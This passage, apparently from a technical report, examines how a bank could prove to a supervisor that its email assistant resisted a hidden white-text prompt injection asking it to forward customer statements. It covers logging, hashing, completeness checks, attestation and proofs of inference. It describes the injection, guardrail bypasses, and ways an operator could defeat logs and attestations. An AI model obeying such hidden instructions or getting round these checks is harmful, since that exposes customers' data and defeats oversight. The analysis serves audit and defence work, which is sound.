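Comparing the two copies of the email would show whether the mail software had removed the white text before the email reached the model.

The record also keeps proposed tool calls separate from completed ones. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, do this with two events that share an identifier, one recording the arguments before the call and the other recording the result after it. If the bank logged only completed calls, the log would omit a forwarding attempt that the guardrail stopped. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, also record the model an operator requested separately from the one that ran, since a general product name can lead to different dated versions. Both model fields are optional in their format, and they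 have not reported testing it in operation. It is harder for the bank to prove that the version in its log is the one that ran.

The assistant's permissions affect how much credit the model deserves for resisting an attack. If the assistant had no access to customer files, an attempt to obtain them would have failed whatever the model did. Tool histories often lack this context. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a log that shows an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) supplies some of this context by linking the tool call to a session, a step in the agent's plan and the token that granted permission.

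Where an employee approves the assistant's actions, the record should include what the employee saw. Someone who approved the reply on a screen that hid the white text did not review the attack. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes a broader case for such fields. Its thesis is that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many failures in work that people and AI systems share. The proposed additions include:

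- transfers of authority between people and the system
- the system's declared role and the role it actually played
- points at which a person exercised oversight
- attempts to repair a mistake
- who owned the final decision

At the bank, comparing roles might reveal that an assistant approved to draft replies had begun sending them. The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and a real dispute over an Air Canada chatbot, so the scheme's value in routine use is still uncertain.

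If the assistant simply ignored the white text, probably nobody at the bank knew on 12 October that there had been an attack. The security team must record its later finding as a new, dated entry and leave the October entries unchanged. Otherwise the supervisor cannot tell what the system recorded at the time from what the bank worked out afterwards.

### Outcomes that look alike

In each of the following cases, the customer statements stay in the bank:

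| What happened | Trace in the record | Was it resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the hidden instruction and carried on with the enquiry | Instruction present in the model's text, no forwarding proposed | Yes, by the model |
| The model declined the instruction openly | Refusal in the model's output | Yes, by the model |
| A guardrail blocked the forwarding | Forwarding proposed, then blocked under a named rule | Yes, by the guardrail, after the model had given in |
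| An employee rejected the forwarding | Forwarding proposed, then rejected by a reviewer | By the bank's procedures, but not by the assistant |
| Mail software removed the white text | The two copies of the email differ | Not by the assistant, which never saw the attack |
| The outgoing mail server was down | Forwarding proposed and allowed, then a delivery error | No, the bank was lucky |
| The assistant timed out before reading the email | Timeout, no model output | No |

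The bank may deserve credit if it set up the mail software's stripping as a safeguard, but its statement to the supervisor should then be about the mail software.

Existing products record some of these differences, but the names they use can mislead. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the company's service returns the code "refusal" when classifiers that monitor the output intervene. If a bank copied this code into its log, readers might think the model had chosen to refuse when a separate filter had acted. Amazon's cloud service uses the clearer code "guardrail_intervened", but it supplies details of the assessment only if the operator has switched on tracing, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* shows that those details can include the guardrail's identifier and version, which the bank needs for its policy field.

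Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate codes for a guardrail's intervention, filtered content, a classifier's refusal, a pause for human input and a cancellation. It has no separate code for a model that reads a hidden instruction, ignores it and carries on with its work. That run would presumably end with "endTurn", the code for any ordinary reply. The bank's best possible result on 12 October would therefore look the same in the record as a day without an attack, unless the record also contained the email.

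Even the full record may not explain why the model ignored the instruction. It might have recognised an attack or failed to work out how to forward a file. Ojewale and colleagues concede that audit trails establish the order of events but not their causes. Reasoning traces can help, and *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that without them investigators struggle to tell prompt injection from an agent's own harmful mistakes. But a model's written reasoning does not always match what determined its output. The bank can claim that the attack failed on 12 October without knowing the cause, but the cause matters a great deal for predicting how the assistant will treat the next email.

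### Keeping the email or only its hash

Kamimura's rule on content is that "The original prompt MUST NOT be stored." Its stated purpose is to keep the log from becoming a collection of harmful material. Without the rule, a log of attacks on an image generator such as Grok would contain photographs of real people next to requests to undress them. The January version limited the ban to readable text in the signed statements. The current wording has no such limit, but its purpose suggests that it too applies only to the log, not to every copy the operator holds.

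A supervisor cannot judge an attack from its hash. *Clawed and Dangerous* recommends hashing tool inputs and outputs to preserve auditability, but this works only if someone keeps the originals. With hashes alone, the bank's security team could not have searched its October emails for white text.

It is better to put the hash in the log and keep the email elsewhere. In March the bank gives the email to the supervisor, who computes its hash and compares it with the October entry. If they match, this is the email the bank recorded. The bank has to preserve the exact bytes, since a mail program that changes the line breaks also changes the hash. The bank might also refuse to hand over the email, and the supervisor cannot recover it from the hash.

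Hashes can fail to conceal text that is easy to guess. If an email follows a known template and the only unknown part is an eight-digit account number, an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million versions within minutes and find the one that matches. Kamimura suggests access controls, limits on the number of queries and short retention periods, but these do little once somebody has copied the hashes.

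Adding a salt, a long random value r, is a stronger defence. The bank records

H(r ‖ email)

and stores r with the email. Without r, an outsider cannot test guesses. The salt does not allow the bank to substitute a different email later, because it would need to find two inputs with the same hash. In January, Kamimura warned that salts complicate checks by outsiders who do not have them. For the bank this is a small problem, since a supervisor who may read the email can receive the salt too. One real cost is that identical emails no longer produce identical hashes, so an outsider cannot count how often the same attack arrived.

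The bank can also split the email into parts, such as the address lines, the visible text and the hidden text, and give each part its own salt and place in a small Merkle tree. It could then disclose the hidden instruction with an inclusion proof and withhold the customer's details. The supervisor would see less of the context and might reasonably ask for the rest.

Ojewale and colleagues likewise favour hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access rules. They also want the system to log each inspection of those records. The store of fuller records needs its own strong protection because it holds both customers' messages and working attacks. Bengio and colleagues note Google's warning that agent logs can become targets.

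At some point the bank will have to delete the email, but it cannot remove an entry from an append-only log without breaking the proofs. Engineers get around this by destroying keys, a method known as crypto-shredding:

1. When the email arrives, the software creates a key for that email alone.
2. It encrypts the email and the salt with the key, and puts only the salted hash in the log.
3. It keeps the key in a separate system.
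4. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key and every backup of it.

Once the bank destroys the key, the encrypted copy becomes unreadable, but the log still passes every check. Without a salt, someone could still guess the contents and check each guess against the hash left in the log.

Destroying the key also destroys the bank's evidence. Kamimura suggests keeping events for at least six months in voluntary schemes and at least two years where record-keeping rules apply, but those periods are of little use if the content disappears sooner. A bank that destroyed its email keys after 90 days would have lost the 12 October message by mid-January, two months before the supervisor asked about it.

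## How can anyone tell that nothing was left out?

A log can mislead even if every entry is accurate and unaltered, because the operator decides what goes into it. The bank could record the attacks its assistant resisted and omit the ones that succeeded. As Doğru (2026) writes in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, hash chains reveal the removal of existing records but "are silent about records that were never created".

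### The completeness rule

The refusal-events draft addresses part of this problem by requiring exactly one outcome for each attempt. Kamimura states the rule as a sum:

attempts = denials + generations + errors

Take an image generator that receives six requests in a morning. It should have refused the fourth but produced the image. The table shows an honest log and three logs that conceal what happened:

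| Request | Honest log | Outcome missing | Outcome moved | Pair deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DENY | DENY | DENY | DENY |
| 2 | GENERATE | GENERATE | GENERATE | GENERATE |
| 3 | GENERATE | GENERATE | GENERATE, GENERATE | GENERATE |
| 4 | GENERATE | no outcome | no outcome | no entry at all |
| 5 | ERROR | ERROR | ERROR | ERROR |
| 6 | DENY | DENY | DENY | DENY |
| Sum | 6 = 2 + 3 + 1 | 6 ≠ 2 + 2 + 1 | 6 = 2 + 3 + 1 | 5 = 2 + 2 + 1 |
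| Result | Passes | Fails | Fails, although the sum is correct | Passes |

The third log shows why comparing totals is not enough. The supervisor or an auditor must also match each outcome to its attempt, because the draft advises transparency services not to enforce the rule.

An outcome may be missing because the system is still working on the request. Yamakawa (2026), who uses the same rule for legal AI software, suggests waiting 60 seconds and allows at most 300. After that, the software may add a timeout error. Supervisors should count these errors separately, because they balance the sum without showing what the system did. A five-minute limit is also poorly suited to human review. Kamimura instead asks operators to document how long outcomes can take.

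The last log passes even though the embarrassing request is missing. Kamimura acknowledges that the sum stays correct when an attempt is removed together with its outcome. The log would also be the same if the generator had never logged the fourth request, a gap Kamimura acknowledges too. Hardware attestation may help, but according to the draft it does not by itself establish that the system logged every request.

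Yamakawa's claim that the rule "prevents selective logging" is too strong, as the last column shows. The claim comes from a draft that has since expired, *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*.

### Fixing the number of events

The two gaps differ in that an outsider who already has a fingerprint of the log can detect that the operator later deleted a pair.

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, sets out general requirements for records of automated decisions, including such outside fingerprints. Yamakawa's version spells out what the operator should keep for each batch of events:

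- the top value of the batch's Merkle tree
- the number of events
- the identifiers and times of the first and last events
- the time of anchoring, with proof from the outside service

The honest log above has six attempts and six outcomes, twelve events in total. Once the operator has anchored that batch, a log with ten events no longer matches it.

The number of events also needs checking, because the timestamp token in Yamakawa's design covers the top value but not the number written next to it. To check it, the supervisor should ask for the hashes of all the events and recompute the top value. For a batch of 1,000 events, the hashes total 32 kilobytes, and the supervisor doesn't need to see any of the customers' emails.

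In some trees, even the top value does not determine the number of entries. *Content Provenance Profile (CPP) Core* (Kamimura, 2026) describes a format for photographs and other media that fills incomplete trees by repeating the last entry, so the three entries a, b, c produce the same top value as the four entries a, b, c, c. The draft now requires verifiers to compare the tree's size with a separately sealed count. Yamakawa's tree avoids this problem because it does not repeat entries.

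None of this reveals events removed before anchoring. The operator can remove the fourth request and its outcome, then anchor the remaining ten events as if they were the whole batch. Yamakawa's lowest level of conformance requires no outside anchoring, the middle level requires it daily, and the top level requires it hourly. The strictest certification in Kamimura (2026), *A SCITT Profile for Verifiable Audit Trails in Algorithmic Trading*, requires it every minute.

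Frequent anchoring leaves people less time to remove an entry afterwards, but the bank could program its logger to skip any message to an unapproved address. The logger would skip the message within milliseconds, so even anchoring every minute would be too late to prevent the omission.

The trading draft adds two checks. Each event carries a number one higher than the last, and the transparency service must reject an event that breaks the sequence. The system also records a regular "heartbeat" to show that logging is still running. This would reveal a long outage but not a single skipped email. The numbering can also miss a skipped event, because the operator's own software assigns the numbers and need not give one to an event it doesn't log. Kamimura says that these measures help detect omissions but do not guarantee that the log is complete.

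### Counts from outside the log

To find an event that never entered the log, the supervisor needs some trace of it elsewhere.

Users could hold such traces. Before running any safety check, the system would send the user a signed receipt containing a hash of the request. The supervisor could later check the log for a matching entry. Even without receipts, the Reuters reporters who tested Grok had 98 prompts and the responses. If X had kept a log of attempts and outcomes, the European Commission could have checked whether all 98 were in it.

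But someone has to collect the receipts, and the sender of a malicious email is unlikely to submit one. Experience with website certificates is discouraging. In the VAP draft, Kamimura notes that the "gossip" protocols for comparing different people's views of a certificate log never came into wide use. Software would probably have to submit the receipts automatically.

If another company hosts the model, it already counts the bank's calls for billing, and that count can be compared with the log. Suppose the bank's log for October shows 36,000 calls and the invoice shows 36,900. The extra 900 might come from staff testing the assistant, from automatic retries or from 300 unlogged emails that needed three calls each. The comparison could expose large-scale omission, but two missing emails would be too few to distinguish from retries. The hosting company also has some interest in its model's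 reputation for security, so it is not a fully impartial source.

Records from the outgoing mail server are more useful for checking the bank's claim. A forwarded statement has to leave through some channel, and the server's list of recipients might show a message that is missing from the assistant's log.

Doğru proposes a formal comparison of this kind for databases. A gateway sits between an AI system and the database and issues a receipt each time it releases data. The database separately counts the queries it runs. An auditor takes the counts at the start and end of a period, identifies which tables the new queries touched, and checks whether any receipt from that period names those tables. Each item then gets one of five results:

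- Matched: both records account for it.
- Observed without a receipt: the database ran a query on a table that no receipt names.
- Receipt without an observation: a receipt names a table for which the database counted no activity.
- Excluded: a rule declared beforehand removed the item from the comparison.
- Indeterminate: the evidence does not settle the matter.

The auditor can't simply compare the number of receipts with the number of queries, because one request can cause several queries. This makes the check rather coarse, since a single receipt for the customer table can account for any number of queries to that table in the same period. The bank's assistant reads customer files all day, so the method might reveal that it had opened the payroll table, but probably not that it had opened one extra customer file. Checking over shorter periods would help somewhat.

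False alarms are also possible. In the previous revision of the draft, Doğru (2026) reports that a receipt dated three seconds outside a two-hour period made the software warn of a possible gateway bypass. The draft now treats such a case as indeterminate unless the operator has declared a limit on the difference between the two clocks and the receipt falls outside it. If a counter goes down during the period, the whole comparison fails, so resetting the counters cannot produce a clean result.

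The bank would often run both the gateway and the database, so it could suppress the counts or write exclusion rules that remove awkward queries. The auditor's result has to list each exclusion and its rule, but the rule may still be unfair. Doğru concludes that protection against the operator requires a count that the operator cannot write to. The same revision reports one implementation, in production at one site since July 2026, so there is little evidence from practice.

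A separate firm could keep such a count by receiving incoming mail first and recording a hash of each email before the assistant saw it. The bank could not later deny that an email had arrived. But the bank could still route some mail around the firm, and the firm might be reluctant to embarrass a paying client.

The firm could be more confident that nothing was left out if it also ran the outgoing mail server and refused any message from the assistant that lacked a receipt, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. Any attempt to forward a message without logging it would then fail, unless the assistant had another way to send data out.

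### Secret test requests

The supervisor can also send the assistant emails that look like ordinary mail, keep its own record of them, and later ask for the matching log entries.

The bank should anchor its log for the whole period before the supervisor reveals which emails were tests. Otherwise the bank could add any missing entries. The supervisor also needs proof that each test email reached the assistant, since a spam filter may have stopped it.

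Let f be the share of requests that go unlogged and n the number of tests. The chance that the log contains one particular test is 1 − f. If the tests are independent, the chance that it contains all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of requests go unlogged, 60 tests give 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Rarer omissions require many more tests:

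| Share of requests unlogged | Chance that 60 tests find a gap | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 45.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 2,995 |

Even if all 60 tests appear in the log, the supervisor cannot conclude that the log is complete. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with an omission rate of up to 4.9%. For an assistant that handles 100,000 emails a month, that rate would mean almost 4,900 missing emails.

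The formula assumes that the bank omits requests at random. A dishonest bank would more likely omit only the attacks that succeeded, in which case harmless test emails would never reveal a gap. The supervisor would have to send real attacks, aimed at dummy customer accounts so that nobody is harmed if one succeeds. If 2% of these attacks succeed and the bank hides every success, f is 2% for the tests. Sixty tests would then have a 70% chance of exposing a gap, and 149 would have a 95% chance. When an attack succeeds, the dummy statements arrive at the supervisor's address, so the supervisor knows what the log should contain.

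Omissions can also cluster in time. If the logger fails for four hours in a 30-day month, there is a 28% chance that at least one of 60 tests sent at random times will hit the outage. If all 60 are sent together at one random moment, the chance falls to about 0.6%, because they either all hit it or all miss it.

The other assumption is that the bank cannot recognise the tests. It might notice that several emails came from the same new domain, or that they concerned customers with no transaction history. If the bank recognises half of the tests and logs all of those, an omission rate of 5% falls to 2.5% among the tests, and the chance that 60 tests find a gap falls from 95% to 78%. If the bank recognises and logs every test, the supervisor will find no gap, however many it sends.

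## Can an operator prove which model and which safeguard were running?

Even a complete log can name the wrong system. If the entry for 12 October reads "model 4.2, outgoing mail policy 14", the bank wrote that description, and a Merkle tree can't prove that it matches the software that answered the email. The bank may also be wrong without knowing it, because another company probably hosts the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways such a company can save money without telling its customers. It can switch to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) less precisely, cut the text that the model reads, or return an old answer to a similar request. Bugs can also change what customers receive. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that served the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were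 only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools.

The bank could support its log entry with a hardware attestation or a mathematical proof of the model's calculation, or by keeping the model and running the email through it again.

### What the hardware signs

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated part of a processor or cloud machine. The machine's owner can start a program there but is not supposed to be able to read or alter it while it runs. At the bank, attestation would work like this:

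1. The bank loads the assistant's program into the TEE. As it loads, the platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement, m.
2. The email x arrives and the program writes a reply r. The program then calculates d = H(x, r).
3. The platform puts m and d into a document and signs it with a key that the bank never holds. Certificates link this key to the platform's maker, such as Intel or Amazon.
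4. The supervisor checks the signature and certificates, calculates m from a copy of the program and d from the email and reply, and compares both with the document.

If everything matches, the program with measurement m produced this reply to this email. Someone still has to read the source code, because the program itself calculates d. A program that hashed a harmless reply and sent a different one would also have a valid measurement.

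Nothing in d records when the run took place. Unless the platform adds its own timestamp, the bank could give the assistant the old email in March and get a new attestation. To rule this out, the bank should include the signed document in the batch it registers on 12 October.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this method against developers who advertise a guardrail but skip it, misconfigure it or run an altered copy. Users of an online agent can't check whether the guardrail is running as advertised, because developers usually keep the agent's instructions secret. Jin and colleagues therefore put a public guardrail inside a wrapper program, which the TEE measures before the developer loads the private agent. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper, which applies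 the guardrail.

They built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram. It ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe, and the other was Loki, a tool that checks facts by searching the web. Jin and colleagues then simulated three kinds of tampering:

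| Tampering | What exposed it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | The measurement did not match | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a random byte of the attestation | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| Changing the reply shown to the user | The hash of the input and reply did not match | 100 of 100 |

As with the AuditWeave trials, these results follow from the design.

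Running inside the TEE made replies 25% to 38% slower and the guardrails 28% to 30% slower. Producing an attestation took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, or about $140 a month, which is trivial for a bank. That was 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw, mainly because a Nitro Enclave has to hold the entire system in memory.

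A bigger problem is that the attestation leaves out much of the system. The developer loads the agent after the measurement, so if the bank changed its assistant's instructions on 20 October, m would stay the same. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on other companies' servers. The measured code shows which service it called, and certificate checks can confirm that the real service answered, but neither shows which version of the model the service ran. In the Telegram demonstration, the hash also covered only the agent's reply, not the user's message, so a document of that kind would have no link to the email of 12 October.

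Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as "proof of safety". Guardrails make mistakes, and because this one must be public, a malicious developer can study it and find harmful replies it lets through. A financial news agent, for example, could jailbreak its guardrail and then present a valid attestation along with misleading advice. The agent might also bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the TEE, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not executable code.

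### Linking a test result to a later answer

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, bring the model itself into the TEE and connect it to a test result:

1. The model's maker sends the encrypted weights to a TEE. An auditor sends encrypted test questions and the program that scores the answers. Neither party sees the other's material, so the maker can't prepare the model for the questions.
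2. The TEE runs the test. The platform signs the hashes of the model and the test together with the result R, and this attestation goes into a transparency log.
3. When the model enters service, another TEE hashes the weights and stops if they differ from the audited ones.
4. For each email, the platform signs a statement that links the model's hash, the email, the reply and R.

If the test measured resistance to prompt injection, the supervisor could confirm in March that the model with that score had answered on 12 October. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator must show in court after an accident that an audited model was driving. Step 3 would also reveal whether an employee had installed the wrong version by mistake.

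Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same model on ordinary machines. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the costs are per token:

| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
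| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores, same hourly price as the TEE | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The TEE took 2.2 times as long per token as the ordinary four-core processor and 48 times as long as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the four-core processor, not the TEE, with the GPU. At the TEE's speed, a 300-token reply would take nearly three minutes.

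The protocol also lets a maker audit a compressed copy and serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. However, a safety score for the compressed copy is only approximate evidence about the full model, because the two can perform differently. The compressed model in the TEE answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the uncompressed one on the GPU answered 58.9% correctly. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to precision and context size.

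Most of the slowness came from running the model without a GPU, and some GPUs can now produce attestations themselves. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes attestation on Nvidia's H100 as usable today. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that such GPUs could cut the overhead to as little as five times and run the Llama model uncompressed, but they noted that the technology did not yet support using several GPUs together. Song adds that these attestations do not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

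The bank can't do any of this alone if another company holds the weights, because the hosting company would have to run the TEE. Anthropic has researched servers that can prove they are trustworthy, but the stated aims of that research are to protect customers' data and Anthropic's own weights.

### Proving the calculation

A proof of inference is a file showing that a particular model produces a particular answer to a particular text. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't reveal anything else, such as the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve, on 2 November. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) described another the same month.

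Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which in Sable is derived from Merkle trees. Each multiplication and rounding step becomes an equation, and the proof must show that all the equations hold.

The supervisor can check this without repeating the calculation. The proof represents long lists of numbers as polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree k, in one variable, agree at no more than k points. A point chosen at random from a huge set therefore almost always exposes a false claim. Solberg uses a procedure called sumcheck, in which a false total over 2ⁿ values survives n rounds of such checks with a probability of at most

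nk / |F|

where |F| is the number of values from which the random points come. For most of Sable's checks, |F| is about 2¹²⁴. The random points come from hashes of the proof itself, so the supervisor doesn't have to be present when the bank creates it.

Proofs of this kind were very slow until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), proving one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model took about 13.9 hours, although the proof covered only a sample of the layers. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. According to Solberg, FlashProve can prove about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with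 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion.

At these speeds the bank could prove every answer. If each of its 36,000 model calls in October contained 4,096 tokens, Sable would need about 925 hours of GPU time, costing about $2,300. Two GPUs could do the work within the month. Storage would be a bigger inconvenience, because each proof is 135 megabytes and the month's proofs would fill nearly 5 terabytes. The bank could instead store only the inputs and answers, and prove an answer when the supervisor asks about it.

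But the bank would have to use the whole-number version from the start. On a standard test text, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions. If the bank had run the original in October, a proof made in March would probably be about a different reply. The bank would lose little speed by using Sable's version, which generated text slightly faster than a common 8-bit version when serving one request and at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32.

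A Sable proof covers everything the model read, including the operator's hidden instructions, and every token of the reply up to where the model stopped. The supervisor would see the white text among the inputs. Solberg says that FlashProve by default checks one token per proof and accepts a shortened reply as valid. A dishonest bank could therefore cut the record just before the model asked to forward the statements. However, FlashProve keeps the weights secret, while about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct them. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable for auditors of models with public weights.

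Song proposes to prove that the model's ordinary calculation, with its usual rounding, was done correctly by checking random samples of it. With the default settings, detection is not guaranteed even when nearly half of the computation or of the generated tokens is wrong. Sampling may be enough to catch a company that regularly serves a cheaper model, but it is poor evidence about one email, because the address that stolen statements are sent to is only a few tokens long.

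### Running the email again

The bank could also preserve the model and repeat the run of 12 October. It would need the same weights, instructions and settings. It would also need the recorded results of tool calls, because the mortgage rates the assistant looked up in October may have changed by March.

Even then, the answer may differ, because computers round fractions and so the order of additions matters. A computer that kept three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Servers process many requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, which affects all the later text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same request, sent 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B, gave 80 different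 answers, although the software always picked the token with the highest score. In *Seal, Then Sample*, 16 of 20 repeated runs matched token for token.

Operators can prevent differences between runs on fixed hardware with software that always adds numbers in the same order, though this tends to slow the model down. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system generates text at normal speed, recalculates the tokens in a fixed order and goes back if the results differ. A supervisor who reruns the model could then check whether the two answers are identical.

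When the machines differ, Karvonen and colleagues compare the answers statistically. A model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. To vary the answers, the software adds random noise gᵢ, scaled by a setting called the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The noise comes from a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce it. The supervisor gives the model the email and the recorded reply, then calculates how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total at each position. The gap is zero when the recorded token has the highest total. A very small gap probably comes from rounding, while a large one suggests a different model or an edited reply. The supervisor averages the gaps and compares that average with those from runs known to be honest.

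In tests of the method, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, it distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in temperature when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. The bank's reply about a mortgage may be shorter than 300 tokens, so the supervisor might have to include other replies from the same day. The bank would also have to add the seed to its record.

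A fingerprint taken while the model runs can give more information. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes about the model's internal values for every 32 tokens, and it detected every change of model, prompt or precision in the paper's own tests. Karvonen and colleagues object that it can miss subtle compression. They also point out that such a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text. For example, a bank employee could write a flattering reply, run it through the model and obtain a valid fingerprint.

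The results of simple guardrails are easier to reproduce than those of models. If version 14 of the bank's mail policy consists of fixed rules, it should give the same result for the same message on any machine.

### Whom the supervisor has to trust

| Evidence | Whom or what the supervisor has to trust |
|---|---|
| Entry signed by the bank | The bank |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker or cloud provider, whoever reviewed the measured code, and any outside service that runs the model |
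| Proof of inference | The cryptography, the checking software, and whoever published the commitment to the weights |
| Repeated run | Whoever preserved the model and whoever runs it again |

The commitment to the weights needs an independent source. Solberg warns that it must never come from the server whose answers are in question, since a dishonest operator could commit to any model it liked. Anyone can recalculate the commitment for a model with public weights, but for a closed model the supervisor has to trust the maker about which weights belong to "model 4.2".

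Researchers have broken some TEEs, and vendors limit what they promise. According to noze, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's declared scope. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of those TEEs could leak the model or the test questions.

The bank could also repeat the October run inside a TEE. The supervisor would then not have to trust whoever repeats it, but would still need to know that the bank had preserved the right model.

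A dishonest bank could defeat all these methods by running two systems. A cheap, unprotected model would answer the email and forward the statements. Before registering that day's log, the bank would give the same email to its approved model, which ignores the white text, and log that model's answer instead. The attestation, the proof and the repeated run would all be genuine but would describe a reply that nobody received. The supervisor could expose this by comparing the logged reply with the one that reached the customer, or with the outgoing mail server's records. If an independent firm ran that server, it could require a valid attestation for the exact text of each message, not just a receipt.

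## Does a resisted attack show that the system is robust?

Suppose the bank can prove that on 12 October the email arrived with its white text intact, the approved model read it, and the reply sent contained no customer statements. The supervisor then knows that one attack failed once, which is weak evidence about how often attacks succeed.

One resisted attack is only weak evidence that an assistant is robust. Suppose the supervisor thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good, resisting 99% of such attacks, or poor, resisting 70%. If the assistant resists an attack, the supervisor should raise the probability that it is good from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.70), or about 59%. If the attack had succeeded, the probability would have fallen to about 3%.

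### How far a clean record goes

Now suppose the assistant has faced n attacks and resisted them all. As with the secret test emails, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ if each attack has the same chance p of succeeding and the results are independent. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, roughly the highest success rate that is still compatible with the record:

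p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 attacks, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Attacks, all resisted | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The email of 12 October is therefore compatible with an assistant that obeys 95% of hidden instructions. A clean record of 300 attacks is much better evidence, but it is still compatible with 1% of attacks succeeding, which is little protection against someone who keeps trying. Over 100 independent tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 300 tries, it is about 95%.

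Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that the company tested, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%, or about one attack in 44. That is a good result, but it's too little evidence to call the problem solved.

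### Attackers who try again

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can overstate or understate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so assuming independence overstates the risk here. This is probably because the 4.7% average combines situations in which the model is easy to fool with others in which it almost never gives in, however often the attacker tries.

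A model can be much easier to attack in some situations than in others. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the next version, Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A log showing no successful attacks on one product is therefore poor evidence that another product built on the same model is robust.

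The formula is too optimistic when attackers learn from their failures. Someone whose email fails can rewrite it and send it again, so the hundredth attempt may be far better than the first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attacks adapted to each defence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks of this kind easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

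The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026), the developer's report on its tests of the model. For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan used the test scenarios to train Shade, a program that learns to write better attacks, against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade against the new model. For coding, Gray Swan also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The browser test used attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7.

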